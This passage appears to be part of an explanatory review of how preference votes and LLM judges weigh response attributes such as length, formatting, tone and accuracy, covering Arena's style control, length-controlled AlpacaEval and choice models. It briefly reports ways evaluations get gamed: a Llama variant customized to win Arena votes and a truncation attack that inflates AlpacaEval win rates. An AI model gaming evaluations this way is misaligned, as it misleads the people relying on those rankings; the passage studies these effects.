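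These reversals are between datasets that differ in their prompts, responses, instructions and people, any of which could be the cause. In one case, the prompts seem to be responsible. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered win rates by 34 points in Community Alignment, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model that learned a fixed penalty for mentioning sustainability could lower the scores of answers to questions where it matters.

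Preferences also differ between people. Annotators in Community Alignment generally preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This was by far the most divisive feature, and giving each annotator a personal weight for it improved predictions slightly.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead has an LLM propose principles that would explain individual choices, then groups similar ones. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten properties from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 properties, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were broader and missed the preference for unsafe responses in Chatbot Arena.

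### Shared labels, different choices

A regression on pooled choices assumes that everyone weights the properties the same way. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges who agree on two responses' properties also choose the same winner. In one case, 19 LLM judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent judgments of insight all found the first more insightful, yet the judges split 8 to 11 on which was better.

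An additive model can account for this case if some judges give more weight to insight and others to specificity. The case therefore suggests that weights differ between judges rather than that attributes interact within one judge's choices.

A study of seven people found a similar pattern. Across 21 cases that Cao and colleagues had chosen because LLMs disagreed on them, pairs of people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. The participants compared only two or three attributes per case, so they may also have disagreed about something they weren't asked to rate.

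The main study used 21 LLM judges, 50,013 pairs of responses and 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes the two least reliable judges and counts only the 22% of comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer with the responses in both orders. When judges read each pair only once, in one order, agreement fell to 69.5%.

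Cao and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum to each judge's choices. Fitting the same judge on different halves of the data gave very similar weights, but the weights differed considerably between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. The correlation was 0.58 when every judge's model used the same attribute labels, so the differences don't come only from how the judges perceive the responses. The sums predicted about 82% of the judges' choices.

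Cao and colleagues selected cases in which two judges each gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They may have weighted the attributes differently, but the disagreement could also come from interactions between attributes, attributes on which one judge was inconsistent, or randomness in the overall choices.

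### How much a sum of labels misses

Three of these studies also report how well an unrestricted model predicts the same kind of choices. Such a model takes the responses themselves as input and can learn any combination of properties. The rows of the table use different data, so scores can only be compared within a row. AUC measures how well a model predicts choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

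| Study | Choices predicted | Sum of attributes | Unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | HH-RLHF | 71.3% | about 72% |
| Movva and colleagues | Average of seven datasets | AUC 0.672 | AUC 0.766 |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B | 17 sources | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B | 17 sources | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Cao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B | 17 sources | 74.3% | 75.7% |
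| Cao and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout | 17 sources | 72.0% | 68.5% |

The comparison in the first row is approximate. Sharma and colleagues took the 72% from an earlier paper on a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and they measured their own model's accuracy on 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. In the JudgeProfile rows, the unrestricted model is the named LLM after further training on the choices, and the sum uses that LLM's attribute labels. These choices include human choices, AI judges' choices and benchmark answers.

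The gap is widest for the automatically discovered features, which capture about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Part of the loss comes from compressing each pair into a few features, since a regression on the full embeddings, which is still a weighted sum, reaches an AUC of roughly 0.70. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right, so their results can't show how correctness combines with style.

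These gaps don't isolate the effect of interactions, because an unrestricted model can also use properties that nobody labelled, and further training may improve how well an LLM represents the responses. Cao and colleagues suggest that interactions and weights that vary with the prompt may explain why training beat the weighted sum for three of the four LLMs, but they didn't fit a model to test this.

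A small gap doesn't establish additivity either. GPT-4 saw the conversation when it compared Sharma's pairs on properties such as "relevant", "informative" and "better written". Detail makes an answer more informative only if the user needed it, so the "informative" label may already contain an interaction between detail and prompt. The sum would then look adequate for the same reason that adding a "match" attribute made the reversal case additive.

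### Decision trees and SHAP values

A better test gives the same labels to a model that allows interactions. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They studied step-by-step answers to 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Their 12 attributes included correctness, completeness, conciseness and plausibility (whether an answer sounds right, regardless of its truth).

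To interpret the trees, they calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the attributes. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals a response's attributes one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. An attribute's SHAP value is the average change it makes to the prediction over all possible orders.

In the reversal case, the average score is 2.5 if the four kinds of answer are equally common. The right and assertive answer scores 4. If we reveal assertiveness first, the prediction stays at 2.5, because assertive answers also average 2.5. If we reveal correctness first, the prediction rises to 3.5, and revealing assertiveness then adds 0.5. The SHAP value of assertiveness for this answer is the average of 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. For the wrong and assertive answer, it is −0.25.

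SHAP values therefore show that assertiveness matters here, although its linear weight is zero. They also show that something interacts with assertiveness, because its SHAP value changes sign between two equally assertive answers. But analysts usually rank attributes by the average size of their SHAP values, which hides the interaction. In this example, the average for assertiveness is 0.25, the same as it would be if being assertive added half a point to any answer's score.

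Li, Ganti and colleagues report mainly such rankings, with correctness, plausibility and completeness usually near the top. The rankings show which attributes the trees relied on, but not whether the trees combined them additively. The researchers could check this by computing SHAP interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two attributes from their individual effects. These values would still describe the fitted trees and not the raters, so the researchers would also need to compare the trees' held-out accuracy with that of an additive model. Trees can easily learn spurious interactions from MT-Bench because it has only 80 questions.

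### Errors in the labels

The rationale study also shows that an attribute's estimated effect can change sign depending on which model supplies the labels. For the same human choices on MT-Bench, conciseness counted against an answer when GPT-4o supplied the labels and in its favour when Gemini 2.5 Flash or OLMo 32B did.

Researchers usually check a sample of labels by hand. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* reports that four of its authors reviewed 50 pairs and accepted 93% of the ratings of basic properties and 85% of the errors that GPT-4-Turbo had listed. They could see each label when deciding whether they agreed with it, which probably produces more agreement than labelling the responses independently. The sample was also too small for the rarer properties. The check on whether responses supported the user's stances, the property behind the finding about sycophancy, covered only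 six responses.

LLMs seem least reliable at judging some of the properties that matter most. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Agreement on accuracy should be higher in general, since these cases were selected for disagreement.

Random mistakes in the labels make a property's effect look smaller than it is, which is called attenuation. Suppose the response with more of some property wins 70% of the time, but 15% of the labels wrongly identify which response has more of it. The apparent win rate is then 64%. A low weight on factual errors may therefore mean only that the labeller misses them.

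Labelling mistakes that depend on another property can create or hide an interaction. Suppose the labeller overlooks more errors in assertive answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did. The assertive answers it labels as correct will then include many wrong ones. If the people choosing notice those errors, assertiveness will seem to hurt answers labelled as correct, even if it has no effect on answers that really are correct. Sharma and colleagues got similar results with Claude 2 in place of GPT-4 as the labeller, but this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

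## Leaderboards that control for length, formatting and tone

Sharma, Li and their colleagues regressed people's choices on properties of the responses to learn what people like. Public leaderboards use a similar regression to determine which model is best, estimating how much length and formatting sway the votes and then subtracting those effects.

The best known is Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

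### From votes to scores

Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model $m$ has a single strength $\beta_m$ for all its answers. It rescales the strengths into scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Some models are in far more battles than others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the regression so that this doesn't bias the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to get a place on the leaderboard. Arena now shows each model's score alongside its rank and a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks that the models' confidence intervals allow.

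A model's strength reflects everything about its answers that wins votes, including their length.

### The 2024 style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024 by the research group that then ran the site, added four features to the regression: an answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. With these features, the formula is

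$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{Ak} - f_{Bk}}{f_{Ak} + f_{Bk}}\right)$$

where $f_{Ak}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer and $\gamma_k$ is the weight on that feature. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The last step, normalizing, divides by the standard deviation across battles so that the weights are comparable.

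LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length dominates. Formatting seems to matter more when length is left out, because long answers also tend to have more lists and headers.

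Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. A's lead in log-odds is 0.405, and length accounts for 0.249 of it. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to a win rate of 54%, so the correction shrinks A's lead from 70 points to 27.

Many models have similar scores, so corrections of this size can change their ranks a lot. These were the largest changes among the 20 models that LMSYS listed in its overall ranking, with the same models' ranks on hard prompts:

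| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Hard prompts, before | Hard prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 18 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

A model's rank also depends on which attributes are controlled for. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled only for length, to 8th when it controlled only for formatting, and to 10th when it controlled for both. The effects of length and formatting can't be cleanly separated with this data, and how they are divided affects a model's rank.

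This formula also differs slightly from the additive models discussed so far, which give each response its own total and predict the choice from the difference between the totals. Arena's proportional difference can't be written that way. A 200-token answer is ahead of a 100-token answer by 0.33, and a 400-token answer is ahead of a 200-token answer by 0.33, but a 400-token answer is ahead of a 100-token answer by only 0.60, where an additive model would give 0.67. For answers of similar length the discrepancy is tiny, and the model behaves almost exactly like an additive model with a logarithmic curve for length.

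### Adding emoji and tone

By April 2025, new models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and five categories of tone to the controls. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's side of the conversation.

| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, emoji and tone only |
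|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The weight on length is almost the same as in 2024. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer one unit higher on the normalized length feature wins with probability $\sigma(0.2381)$, or about 56%, which is equivalent to a 41-point lead on Arena's scale.

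When the controls included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell and Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model had already caused a dispute. LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Chen and colleagues also report raw win rates, which don't adjust for the model or the length of the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers, which could be angry or sarcastic, beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suspect this happens because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

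If they are right, a hostile tone wins votes when the prompt asks for an insult and presumably loses them otherwise. A single weight averages over both kinds of prompt, as in the reversal case, and the fitted weight on a very negative tone is almost exactly zero. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation by fitting separate weights for different kinds of prompts.

### Style control in late 2026

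Arena has used the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The text leaderboard appears to use the same four features as in 2024. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, lists no change to them up to late October 2026, and Huang and colleagues used the same four when they copied Arena's method that month. Emoji and tone don't seem to be part of the default score, although Chen and colleagues had planned to extend sentiment control to every category. LMArena has published its ranking code, including the extension for style features.

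Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. In these battles, people favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena's regression now also controls for these two effects, with a term for each.

The search leaderboard is an exception. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it investigated.

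*RSI Arena* also provides new estimates of the weights. In that project, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots in two rounds in October 2026. Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's formula separately to 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second.

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, round 1 | *RSI Arena*, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
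| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |

Between the two rounds, the weight on bold text vanished and the weight on length more than doubled, but the sum of the four weights barely changed, as typically happens when features are collinear. With so few votes, the individual weights are very uncertain, and the two rounds' confidence intervals overlap for every feature. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win about two thirds of the time in either round, compared with 58% with Arena's 2024 weights.

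### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two anonymous replies, one from the model they were already using and one from another model.

Scale AI's regression has the same form as Arena's. Its three style features are the differences in token count, Markdown elements (such as headers, bold text and lists) and loading time. It also includes a term for whether a model was already in the conversation. Unlike Arena, Scale AI describes the length feature as a plain difference, so 20 tokens against 40 counts the same as 2,000 against 2,020.

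Users preferred longer and more formatted answers. A reply 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. The table shows how each control changed some models' ranks.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
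| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without Markdown, so it gained four places when Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone. The "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, lost five places when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone but only one with all three controls. Long answers probably take longer to load, so adding length to the regression may shift some of the estimated effect from loading time to length.

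Scale AI suggests that users may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, though it acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. For example, the slower answers may have been better because the model reasoned for longer. If so, controlling for loading time penalizes a model for the reasoning that improved its answers.

### A separate length weight for each model

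Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the choices of an LLM judge. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the formula is

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

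- $\theta_m$ is the model's general strength, as in Arena's formula.
- $\phi_{m,b}$ is the weight on length, and each model has its own. The tanh function flattens out, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. It is the same for every model, but $\psi_m$, which varies by model, determines how strongly it affects the result.

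Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once from all the models together, then fit the other terms for one model at a time, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the instructions.

The formula therefore lets the effect of length vary by model, which Arena's does not. It also lets models differ in how well they perform on hard instructions. However, each model's length weight is the same for every instruction, so a long answer gets as much credit for its length when the instruction asks for a single word as when it asks for an essay.

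GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

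That higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Chatbot Arena's users did. It doesn't show that length is worthless to people, because Arena had no style control at the time and its ranking still included whatever value users put on length.

### Is length style or substance?

To introduce style control, LMSYS described two hypothetical models, one that gives accurate but terse answers and another that gives less accurate answers that are long and beautifully formatted. The controlled score is meant to favour the first by separating substance from style.

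The regression has no measure of substance. Each model's strength is whatever remains after subtracting the style terms, so it mixes accuracy with humour, flattery, willingness to answer and any other property the regression leaves out. When Chen and colleagues added tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama fell, which implies that part of their earlier "substance" was tone. Separating accuracy from the rest would require measuring accuracy directly.

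The style weights can also reflect the quality of an answer's content. Because the regression estimates a separate strength for each model, the weight on length comes mainly from comparing battles between the same models. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual, the weight on length increases, even though the answer may be longer because it covers more of the question.

Suppose that voters care only about useful content, and that one standard deviation more of it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning. If content and length correlate at 0.5, a regression that includes only length will give length a weight of about 0.25, almost exactly Arena's estimate, even though voters don't care about length. Style control would then lower models' scores for giving thorough answers.

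LMSYS acknowledges this problem. It calls its analysis "still observational" and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

An attack on AlpacaEval shows how much the mistake can inflate a win rate. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The truncated answers lost because their content was gone, but without a safeguard, the regression attributed the losses to length. It therefore predicted that the model would do well at equal length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on the length weight, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first, reduced this to 12.2%.

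*RSI Arena* provides a less artificial example. After DeepSeek's agent saw the votes on its first chatbot, it trained a second one whose median answer was 508 tokens instead of 61. The chatbot's style-controlled score relative to a reference model rose from −207 to −35. If extra length were only style, the control should have removed most of its benefit. The new answers probably contained things that a 61-token answer leaves out. However, the training may also have improved the chatbot in other ways, and a single weight may fail to correct for extremely short answers.

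In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) checked whether controlling for style brings a ranking closer to measures of capability. They used 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When the controls also included length and several measures of vocabulary and readability, 36 models moved by at least ten places.

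If formatting and length only distorted the ranking, controlling for them should improve its agreement with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.72 with no control, 0.70 with the formatting control and 0.64 with the fuller control. The formatting control also lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues tested. None of these differences was statistically clear, and because the same models appear in several benchmarks, the seven declines are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be. Still, the results don't support the idea that the controlled ranking is more accurate.

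Controlling for length still makes sense because a developer can easily make a model wordier, and the AlpacaEval results show how much an uncorrected judge rewards this. A leaderboard that discourages padding may be worth having even if it sometimes undervalues thorough answers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also want arenas to randomly vary the formatting of identical answers, which would show how much formatting matters by itself. Length is harder to test this way because it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing what it says.

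### One weight for every prompt and model

In Arena's formula, a list or an extra hundred words has the same effect whatever the user asked and whichever model answered. Zilinskas and colleagues tested several versions of this assumption. They report each effect as the change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation, so +20% raises a 50% chance of winning to about 55%.

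They first looked for interactions between formatting features, such as bold text mattering more in an answer that already has headers. They added all ten pairwise products of their five features (bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji). No single product was significant after correction for multiple tests, and adding them didn't improve the share of votes the model classified correctly. A joint test of all ten was highly significant, so formatting is probably not exactly additive, but any departure seems small. The test could also miss the kind of interaction they were looking for, because they multiplied the differences between the two answers instead of taking the difference between each answer's products.

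The stage of the conversation made a much larger difference. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after a single question, but by only 7.4% when they voted after two or more. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for length and vocabulary, and when they let the effects of formatting vary by topic. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who vote later may simply have different questions or tastes.

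Bold text helped in all 14 subject areas, with estimates from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics. The smaller subjects have wide margins of error, so their order means little. The results by type of task are more interesting:

| Type of task | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +26.7% | −1.0% |
| Writing | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Code | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2% |
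| All tasks together | +19.0% | +0.8% |

Code blocks helped responses in coding and translation but hurt them in writing, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Averaged over every task, the effect nearly disappears. This is the strongest sign in the leaderboard studies that an attribute's effect can reverse depending on the prompt, but the analysis is exploratory. A simple keyword search sorted the prompts by task, nobody has checked its accuracy on these data, and the intervals don't account for the 45 estimates in the full analysis.

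Length showed a different pattern, raising the odds of winning in the fuller model by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. An additive model can represent these diminishing returns with a curve, and Arena's proportional measure already partly accounts for them.

There is less evidence on whether the weights differ between models. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the models into three tiers by rating. Lists raised the odds by 13.8% in the bottom tier and lowered them by 5.4% in the top tier, while bold text helped in all three. They report no significance test for these differences, and the tiers come from the same votes that the regression is meant to explain.

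## A choice model that puts a value on accuracy

Arena's formula has no measure of accuracy. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an LLM score the accuracy of every response in a large set of Arena votes, then estimated how much voters value accuracy compared with length, formatting and tone.

### Votes and accuracy scores

The votes come from two public releases, covering June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. Fradkin and colleagues kept 128,317 votes on English conversations with 105 models. Voters declared a tie 17% of the time and called both responses bad 15% of the time. The researchers fitted their model to 90% of the votes and tested it on the rest.

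They measured 13 features of each response, including its length, formatting, links, readability and tone. The LLM judge GLM 5.2 scored its factual accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the response is fundamentally wrong or made up. If a creative prompt left nothing to check, the judge scored consistency and instruction following instead, so the accuracy score doesn't measure the same thing for every prompt. The average score was 7.5, and 40% of responses got a 10.

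*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) had already fitted a similar model to the same releases, using benchmark results as a proxy for correctness. This treats all of a model's answers as equally correct. But when Fradkin and colleagues scored the responses individually, only 9% of the variance in accuracy scores was between models, and the rest was between responses from the same model.

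### The utility function

The utility of a response, meaning its worth to the voter, is a sum:

$$V = \beta^R \cdot x^R + \beta^M \cdot x^M + \delta_m - \beta^A L(s) + \alpha r$$

- $x^R$ holds the 13 features of the response, and $\beta^R$ their weights.
- $x^M$ holds three facts about the model: its benchmark results, how much text it can take in, and whether it reasons before answering.
- $\delta_m$ is whatever else makes model $m$'s responses more or less popular on average.
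- $L(s)$ is the utility that a response loses by scoring $s$ instead of 10, and $\beta^A$ is the weight on that loss. The weight is 1 for the average user on the average prompt.
- $r$ is 1 if the response appears on the right, which turned out to make almost no difference.

The weights on the features, the model facts and accuracy can vary with both the prompt and the user. Rejecting both responses has a utility of its own, $V_0$, which depends only on the prompt. The probability of choosing A is then

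$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B} + e^{V_0}}$$

If a given user doesn't reject both responses, the log-odds that they choose A are $V_A - V_B$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Unlike ordinary pairwise choices, "both bad" votes show when even the better response was poor. A tie counts as half a vote for each response.

### The curved value of accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimated each of the ten steps in $L$ separately, requiring only that a less accurate response is never better. The table shows the results for a user with average tastes and an average prompt, when the two responses have the same style and come from the same model.

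| Accuracy score | Loss compared with a 10, in log-odds | How often a 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 5.2 | 99% |

A perfect response beats a 7 only 57% of the time, but a 7 beats a 3 in 73% of cases. Few responses score 0, so the last row is imprecise.

No single weight on the score can produce this pattern. If every point were worth the same and a 7 beat a 3 73% of the time, each point would add about 0.25 to the log-odds. A perfect response would then beat a 7 about 68% of the time.

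The curve is compatible with an additive model, because dropping from 10 to 7 in accuracy subtracts 0.29 whether the response is long or short, plain or full of tables. We could make the model linear in accuracy by replacing each score $s$ with $-L(s)$. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how the rubric spaces its scores. If a rubric used the scores from 3 to 10 only for small differences between good answers, the curve would be flat for most of its length.

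The flat top may mean that people don't mind small errors, or that they don't notice them. People can often spot a made-up answer but easily miss a single unsupported claim. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the same problem arises with the low weight on factuality in Hosking and colleagues' study.

A response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, a gain of 0.39 in log-odds, so a longer response scored 7 should narrowly beat a shorter one scored 10. But one standard deviation is a big difference here. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and the spread of lengths implies that a response one standard deviation longer is roughly three times as long.

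### Differences between prompts

To let the weights depend on the prompt, Fradkin and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding and found three directions in the embedding space that best predicted how winning responses differed from losing ones. Each prompt gets a score on each direction, and the first score is highest for prompts whose winning responses are long and heavily formatted.

A one-standard-deviation rise in this score multiplies the penalty for inaccuracy by 0.58. A perfect response then beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time. The same rise increases the value of one standard deviation of length from 0.39 to 0.55.

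Together, these two effects can change which response wins. By these estimates, when a perfect response is compared with one that scores 7 but is a standard deviation longer, the longer one wins 59% of the time on prompts one standard deviation above average on the first score, but only 43% of the time on prompts one standard deviation below. This resembles the earlier example, except that the trade-off between correctness and length depends on the prompt rather than on tone.

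Caoui found that complex language made a response more attractive for mathematics and coding but less attractive for most requests for practical guidance.

### Differences between users

The model assumes that each style weight follows a normal distribution across users. The average weight on emoji is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so 46% of users have a negative weight. The average weight on length is 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so about 9% prefer shorter responses. For tables, 42% prefer a response without one. For accuracy, the researchers ruled out negative weights and estimated that 16% of users give it no weight.

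Fradkin and colleagues inferred the spread of preferences from patterns in the pooled votes rather than by counting users, and they treated every vote as if it came from a different person. Suppose that half of users like emoji and half dislike them, each by 2 in log-odds, and that one response has an accuracy advantage worth 1 in log-odds. If both or neither of the responses have emoji, the more accurate one wins 73% of the time. If only one has emoji, the more accurate response wins 61% of the time, whether or not it is the one with emoji, because many users decide based on the emoji. Each user adds up the two attributes, yet accuracy looks less important in the pooled votes when only one response has emoji.

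A related pattern appears in Arena's votes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that the log-odds between two versions of one model are 1.37 times as large as their scores imply, relative to unrelated models. Versions of one model tend to share the features that voters disagree about, so differences between voters could be the cause. But the researchers note that the data can't distinguish this from each voter tending to judge similar answers more decisively.

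Estimates of users' tastes from single votes depend heavily on how those tastes are assumed to be distributed. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points to a proof that one comparison per user can fail to identify the model with the highest average utility, however many users vote. Fradkin and colleagues can estimate averages and spreads only because they assume the shape of the distribution, and other shapes sometimes fit as well or better. A version that allows negative weights on accuracy predicts votes equally well and estimates that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate responses. Another version, with three types of user, predicts votes better than either. It estimates that 35% of users put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put more than five times the average.

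Some of the apparent differences between people may also come from individuals judging differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They favoured the same response 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate lasting tastes from variation between one vote and the next.

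This matters for their headline result, which comes from a simulation. For each prompt, they picked the best of ten models' responses and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Responses picked for the average user won 54% of the time, and those picked for each user's own tastes won 65%. The simulation assumes that those tastes persist, and they used the fitted model rather than new voters to decide the winners.

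### Which effects are interactions

| Estimate | Kind of effect |
|---|---|
| Errors cost more at the bottom of the accuracy scale | Curve within one attribute |
| The cost of inaccuracy is multiplied by 0.58 | Interaction between accuracy and the prompt |
| 46% of users dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter responses | Interactions between style and the user |
| 16% of users give accuracy no weight | Interaction between accuracy and the user |
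| Accuracy matters more or less in a long or assertive response | Not estimated |

The utility function has no terms for interactions between two attributes of a response, so for a given user and prompt, the model is additive by assumption. The good fit of the curve is therefore not evidence that accuracy and style combine additively.

An interaction that the model leaves out could show up as a difference between users. Assertive wording has an average weight of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.41. These figures may mean that people disagree about assertiveness, as the model assumes. They could also arise if every user liked assertiveness in right answers and disliked it in wrong ones, because its effect would then vary from vote to vote and could average out near zero. A term for accuracy multiplied by assertiveness, computed for each response, would help separate these possibilities.

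Most of the model's predictive gain doesn't require interactions. Fradkin and colleagues compared versions by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives higher probabilities to the votes people cast. On the held-out votes, the full model's log-likelihood is 860 points higher than that of a model based only on which language models are competing. Adding the style features and accuracy scores to the simpler model, with the same weights for every prompt and user, achieves about three quarters of that gain.

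### When the judges disagree

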